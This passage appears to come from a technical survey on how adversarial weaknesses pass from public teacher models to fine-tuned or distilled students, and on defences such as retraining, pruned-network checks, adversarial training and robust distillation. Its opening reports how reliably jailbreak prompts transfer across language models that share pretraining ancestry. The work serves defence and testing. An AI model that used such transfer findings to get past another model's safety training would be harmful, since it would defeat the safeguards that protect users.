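Chang and colleagues' models give a rough idea of how much variety would help. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on every model in a group.

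| Group | Prompts that worked reliably on all |
|---|---|
| Two models from one pretraining run | 16.2% |
| Six models from three runs on one data recipe | 6.8% |
| 75 models, one from each run | 0.5% |

Some of the drop is due to the larger groups. Still, about 16 prompts worked reliably on all 75 models, so using a different ancestor doesn't protect a company from the most general jailbreaks. It does make a prompt found on another company's product less likely to work on the company's own product. With the same safety training, a reliable prompt was about 16 percentage points less likely to carry over between models from different recipes than between models from one run.

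A shared ancestor also affects how well one model's safety test results apply to another. If a developer repeats pretraining on the same data, the new model's most dangerous jailbreak may differ from the one the earlier test identified, even if nothing else in the procedure has changed. If a company instead fine-tunes the tested chat model, the company and anyone else who reads the original results can learn more from them about the new model.

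## Making a student less exposed to attacks on its teacher

A company that adapts a public model can't stop an attacker from downloading the same model. But it can retrain the student so that its internal values are hard to predict from the teacher's, make the student more resistant to small input changes in general, or hide which teacher it used. A defence has to work against attackers who know about it, and few studies have tested that.

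### Moving the student's features away from the teacher's

An attacker can imitate the finance director inside the teacher because the firm's student processes the picture in nearly the same way. To break this link, Wang and colleagues unfroze all the student's layers and retrained it on its own data. They minimised the usual loss under the constraint

Σ ‖|W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x))‖₂ > D, summed over the training pictures x

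T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the values at layer K of the teacher and the student, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. |W| gives more weight to values with strong connections to the next layer. The owner can raise the required distance D as long as accuracy stays acceptable.

On the student that recognises 65 faces, this defence reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. On the iris student, the targeted success rate fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose slightly. Untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both students, so the defence would hardly hinder an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition. Retraining the face student took two hours instead of a few minutes.

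Wang and colleagues see no clear countermeasure, since an attacker without the private data can't repeat the retraining, but they didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. A large distance doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose retraining only added a constant vector c to the values at layer K, and the next layer's biases cancelled it. Then S_K(x) = T_K(x) + c, and for an altered picture x′ and a target picture x_t,

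S_K(x′) − S_K(x_t) = T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)

The firm could make the distance as large as it liked without weakening the attack. Retraining evidently changed the real students in more useful ways, but the firm would have to attack its own student to measure the protection it had gained.

A simpler defence doesn't change the student's weights. The system deletes random pixels from each picture, classifies what remains, and takes a majority vote over three such attempts. With about 40% of pixels deleted, the success rate of targeted attacks on the face-recognition student fell to 30.3%, and the student's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Retraining gave about the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also delete random pixels while crafting the perturbation, so that the perturbation doesn't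 depend on particular pixels.

### Checking the student's answer with pruned networks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, set out to stop untargeted attacks as well. For each pair of classes, they build an extra network from the teacher by pruning it, which means deleting the connections that respond least to pictures of those two classes. They then retrain the unfrozen layers. Networks for different pairs keep different parts of the teacher, so a perturbation made for the whole teacher is unlikely to fool all of them. The system classifies a picture as follows:

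1. The student names a class.
2. The system randomly picks five of the pruned networks that distinguish this class from another.
3. If any of the five disagrees with the student, the system rejects the picture.

Wu and colleagues compared this with the two earlier defences on a student that recognises 83 faces.

| Defence | Accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% |
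| Deleting random pixels | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
| Retraining for distance | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Pruned networks | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% |

Judging by the 49.0%, they seem to have deleted many more pixels than Wang and colleagues did. With the pruned networks, the system rejects or misidentifies about one genuine picture in twelve, and each decision takes 2.1 seconds instead of 0.5 on a single processor core. A firm with 65 employees would need 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 pruned networks, although these networks would share the teacher's frozen weights.

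Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. When the attacker could reproduce the pruned networks exactly, untargeted success rose from 8.5% to 80.1% and targeted success from 6.1% to 26.2%. When the attacker knew the method but not how much of each layer had been pruned, the rates were 40.0% and 10.1%. These tests seem to have used a single pruned network, so the full system may do better. An outside attacker would also lack the staff photographs that determine which connections to prune.

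*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) recommends pruning for a related reason. It calls the student's vulnerability to its teacher's adversarial examples "defect inheritance" and attributes it mainly to copying weights that the new task doesn't need. Someone who wants only a bird classifier can remove much of a general-purpose teacher, along with any flaws in the removed parts. The firm would benefit less, because recognising its employees probably requires most of what the public face recogniser learned.

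### Adversarial training after copying the weights

The student can also learn to withstand perturbations wherever they come from. Adversarial training does this by minimising the loss under the worst perturbation of each training picture:

min over θ of E[max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

In a copied model, this training can overwrite the features that made the teacher worth copying. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared several methods on a teacher trained on ImageNet without labels. The student's task was STL10, and the attack was the universal pattern of Zhou and colleagues.

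| Method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with PGD | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% |

TRADES penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered pictures, MART gives extra weight to pictures the model is unsure about, and Gen-AF was designed for pretrained models. With the first three methods, the attack made little difference, but the students classified poorly even without it. Gen-AF's effect on clean accuracy is unclear, because the study gives the undefended student's clean accuracy as 82.0% in one place and 66.1% in another.

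ZePAD, the new defence in the study, combines three networks. Two start from different public teachers and undergo adversarial training, while the third learns only from the owner's clean pictures. The system averages their class probabilities, weighting each network by its confidence

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the network's highest class probability. The clean network tends to be more confident on ordinary pictures and the other two on altered ones, so the system relies most on whichever suits the picture.

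ZePAD raised the average accuracy under attack of students that recognise house numbers (SVHN) from 13.1% to 87.0% over eleven teachers. Accuracy under attack reached 59.5% when the adversarial training used CIFAR-10 pictures instead of house numbers. Clean accuracy also rose, from 66.4% to 94.6%, but probably because ZePAD includes a network trained on house numbers, while the undefended student apparently kept the teacher's weights frozen. A firm with ten photographs per employee could hardly train such a network on so little data.

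Much of the protection comes from combining different models. In one test on animal pictures, accuracy under attack was 35.5% for the undefended student, 59.4% for a combination of three networks without adversarial training, and 74.7% for the full system.

Lei, Yang and Zhang also gave the attacker both public teachers. Average accuracy under attack was still 86.8% on the animal pictures, but only 52.4% on a task with twenty ImageNet classes. They call this setting white-box, though the attacker apparently had neither the retrained weights nor the clean network. They don't report a test where the attacker repeats the adversarial training on his own pictures and attacks the result. Raising the L∞ budget from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 79.5% to 57.8%. All these attacks were untargeted, so the tests don't cover the later threat-image attack by Lei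 and colleagues.

### Starting from a robust teacher

If the firm distils its student, it can choose a teacher that already withstands attacks. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested how much of this robustness passes to MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They measured each network's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures when attacked directly with twenty steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

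| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student learned from | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 0.0% | Clean pictures | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 44.5% | Clean pictures | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 44.5% | Altered pictures | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 45.8% | Clean pictures | 92.5% | 5.5% |
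| WideResNet trained with TRADES | 56.6% | Clean pictures | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES | 56.6% | Altered pictures | 82.6% | 50.4% |

The student in the second row acquired most of its teacher's robustness without being trained on any adversarial examples. This depended on learning almost entirely from the teacher's outputs. When the correct labels had 1% of the weight in the loss, robust accuracy fell to 28.4%, and at 5% it fell to 9.7%. The firm's student would learn without such labels, which favours robustness.

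Clean pictures worked much less well with the larger WideResNet teachers. The adversarially trained teacher's student was more accurate on clean pictures than its teacher (84.4%) but almost as fragile as an ordinary network. This is likely because the teacher had nearly memorised its training pictures. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same obstacle in ordinary distillation.

Adversarially robust distillation, or ARD, got round this by training the student on altered pictures. Its main loss term is

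T² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

where the factor T is the temperature, T(x) and S(x + δ) are the teacher's and student's outputs, and δ is a perturbation crafted against the student. The student has to give the altered picture the answer that the teacher gives the clean one. An adversarially trained MobileNetV2 without a teacher had a robust accuracy of 46.9%, so ARD added about three percentage points. With the WideResNet teacher, it took 41 hours of training, compared with five for distillation on clean pictures.

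ARD normally finds δ by attacking the correct label, but the public teacher's classes don't include the firm's employees. The firm could instead look for the δ that most increases the mismatch with the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues tried this and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

These attacks used the student's own weights, so attacks crafted on the teacher with the same budget should generally do no better. The student may still be vulnerable at larger budgets, because the outsider can also download the robust teacher, and *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between robust networks at a large budget. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test examples crafted on the teacher.

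### Why stronger teachers can fail

The most robust teacher available isn't always the best choice, even when the student learns from altered pictures. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with public robust teachers and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

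| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's perturbations that also affect the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 19.9% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.5%, which is higher than the same student scored with the strongest teacher. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the smallest of the four teachers also failed.

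The last column compares the teacher's reactions to two perturbations of the same picture, δ_S crafted against the student and δ_T crafted against the teacher. A student's perturbation counts as affecting the teacher if

KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T))

An attack on the student has to bring the teacher's output at least as close to the teacher's output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean picture. The two failing teachers mostly stayed very confident of the right answer on pictures altered to fool the student. Their outputs were little more informative than plain labels, and their students overfitted. Those students' robust accuracy on test pictures peaked during training and then fell by 5.4 and 7.0 percentage points, compared with at most 0.2 for students of the other two teachers.

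Lee and Chung weight each training picture by the entropy of the teacher's output on its altered version, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. With the strongest teacher, weighting raised robust accuracy to 50.3%, from 44.9% for the best earlier distillation method. With a more suitable teacher, it raised accuracy only from 52.6% to 52.7%. Choosing a more suitable teacher therefore improved robust accuracy more than weighting did.

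*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) explains why a confident teacher can harm its student. For each of several architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks using six methods and looked for training pictures that none of the 60 learned to classify robustly. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 5,217 were in this group for ResNet-18, but only 1,559 for a much larger WideResNet. Some pictures apparently require features that a small network can't represent.

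When a student learns only from its teacher's probabilities, the derivative given earlier reduces to q − p, the student's probability for a class minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes, and q and p are the probabilities for the correct one. If the student can't distinguish the classes in a picture, q is about 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the derivative is zero and training on that picture doesn't change the student. But if the teacher gives nearly 1, the derivative stays near −0.5 until the student's score for the correct class rises. The student can raise that score only by memorising random details of the picture, which makes it easier to attack on other pictures. Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network.

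They also compared two real teachers across five distillation methods. On the hard pictures, the first teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 and the second 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. The first teacher's students averaged 40.7% robust accuracy, and the second's averaged 50.6%. To choose a teacher, a developer can adversarially train one network, collect the pictures it fails to learn, and pick a robust teacher with high entropy on altered versions of those pictures. The firm would have to adapt this test because its teacher and student have no classes in common.

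In the first study, the most helpful teachers reacted to the same perturbations as their students. That similarity might also help an attacker's examples transfer from teacher to student, but neither study measured transfer in that direction.

### Hiding the data or the teacher

Keeping the student's training data secret, such as a set of staff photographs, gives little protection when the weakness comes from teacher weights that anyone can download. In tests by Arakelyan and colleagues, an attacker who had only the teacher did at least as well as one who also knew how the owner had trained the student.

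Hiding the teacher would leave the attacker without a model to start from, but only if he can't guess which one it is or identify it with the fingerprinting tests described earlier. Retraining the student to increase its distance from the teacher defeats one such test. After Wang and colleagues did this, the true teacher's Gini coefficient rose above 0.98, so the teacher no longer stood out from the other candidates. A later method by Chen and colleagues, which needs only the student's labels, might still work. Keeping the teacher off public websites isn't a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could pose as a customer who wants to build a student.

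They also suggest training several students from different teachers and letting them vote, so that an adversarial picture has to fool most of the students to succeed. They didn't test this, and an attacker who guessed the teachers could craft one perturbation using all of them.

A company that buys a finished model could also use fingerprinting to check whether it comes from a teacher with a known flaw. Chen and colleagues tested this with teachers that had a planted backdoor and clean versions of the same teachers. They correctly identified the teacher for 19 of 27 students with a backdoored teacher and 15 of 27 with a clean one, so the check is unreliable when the candidate teachers are nearly identical.

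### Testing a student before release

A developer can measure how much of a student's vulnerability comes from its teacher. Suppose the firm's teacher is A, and B is an unrelated public face recogniser.

1. Train the intended student from A and a second student from B, using the same photographs.
2. Set aside pictures that neither student trained on and both classify correctly.
3. Alter each picture once on A and once on B, using the same attack and budget. The attack should target internal layers, because neither teacher has the employees as classes.
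4. Test both sets of altered pictures on both students, along with random noise of the same size.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pictures altered on | A's student fooled | B's student fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 55% |

For A's student, the teacher's examples work 25 percentage points more often than the unrelated model's. This comparison alone could mislead, because A might simply be a better surrogate for any target. The second student rules that out here, since B's examples fool it more often than A's do. Averaged over both students, the advantage of having the right teacher is

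½ · [(60 − 35) + (55 − 30)] = 25 percentage points

As in the digit experiment proposed earlier, the firm should use several small budgets. It also needs enough pictures. Suppose that, out of n pictures, b fool A's student only when altered on A and c only when altered on B. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 500, b = 150 and c = 25, the difference is 25 percentage points and the standard error is 2.4. With 50 pictures and the same proportions, the standard error would be 7.6.

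A large difference in how often the two models' examples fool the student suggests that moving the student's features or changing the teacher would help. If the rates are similar, a new teacher probably won't make the student safer, and the firm should consider adversarial training instead.

The developer should also test a defended student in two further ways. The first is to train another student with the same defence but different photographs, craft adversarial examples on it, and try them on the defended student, as an attacker who knows about the defence would. The second is to attack the defended student using its own weights. If this attack succeeds less often than the one through the teacher, the defence may only be hiding useful gradients. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, which trains a second network of the same design on the first one's outputs.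 It seemed to make networks robust because it hid their gradients, but other researchers later broke it.
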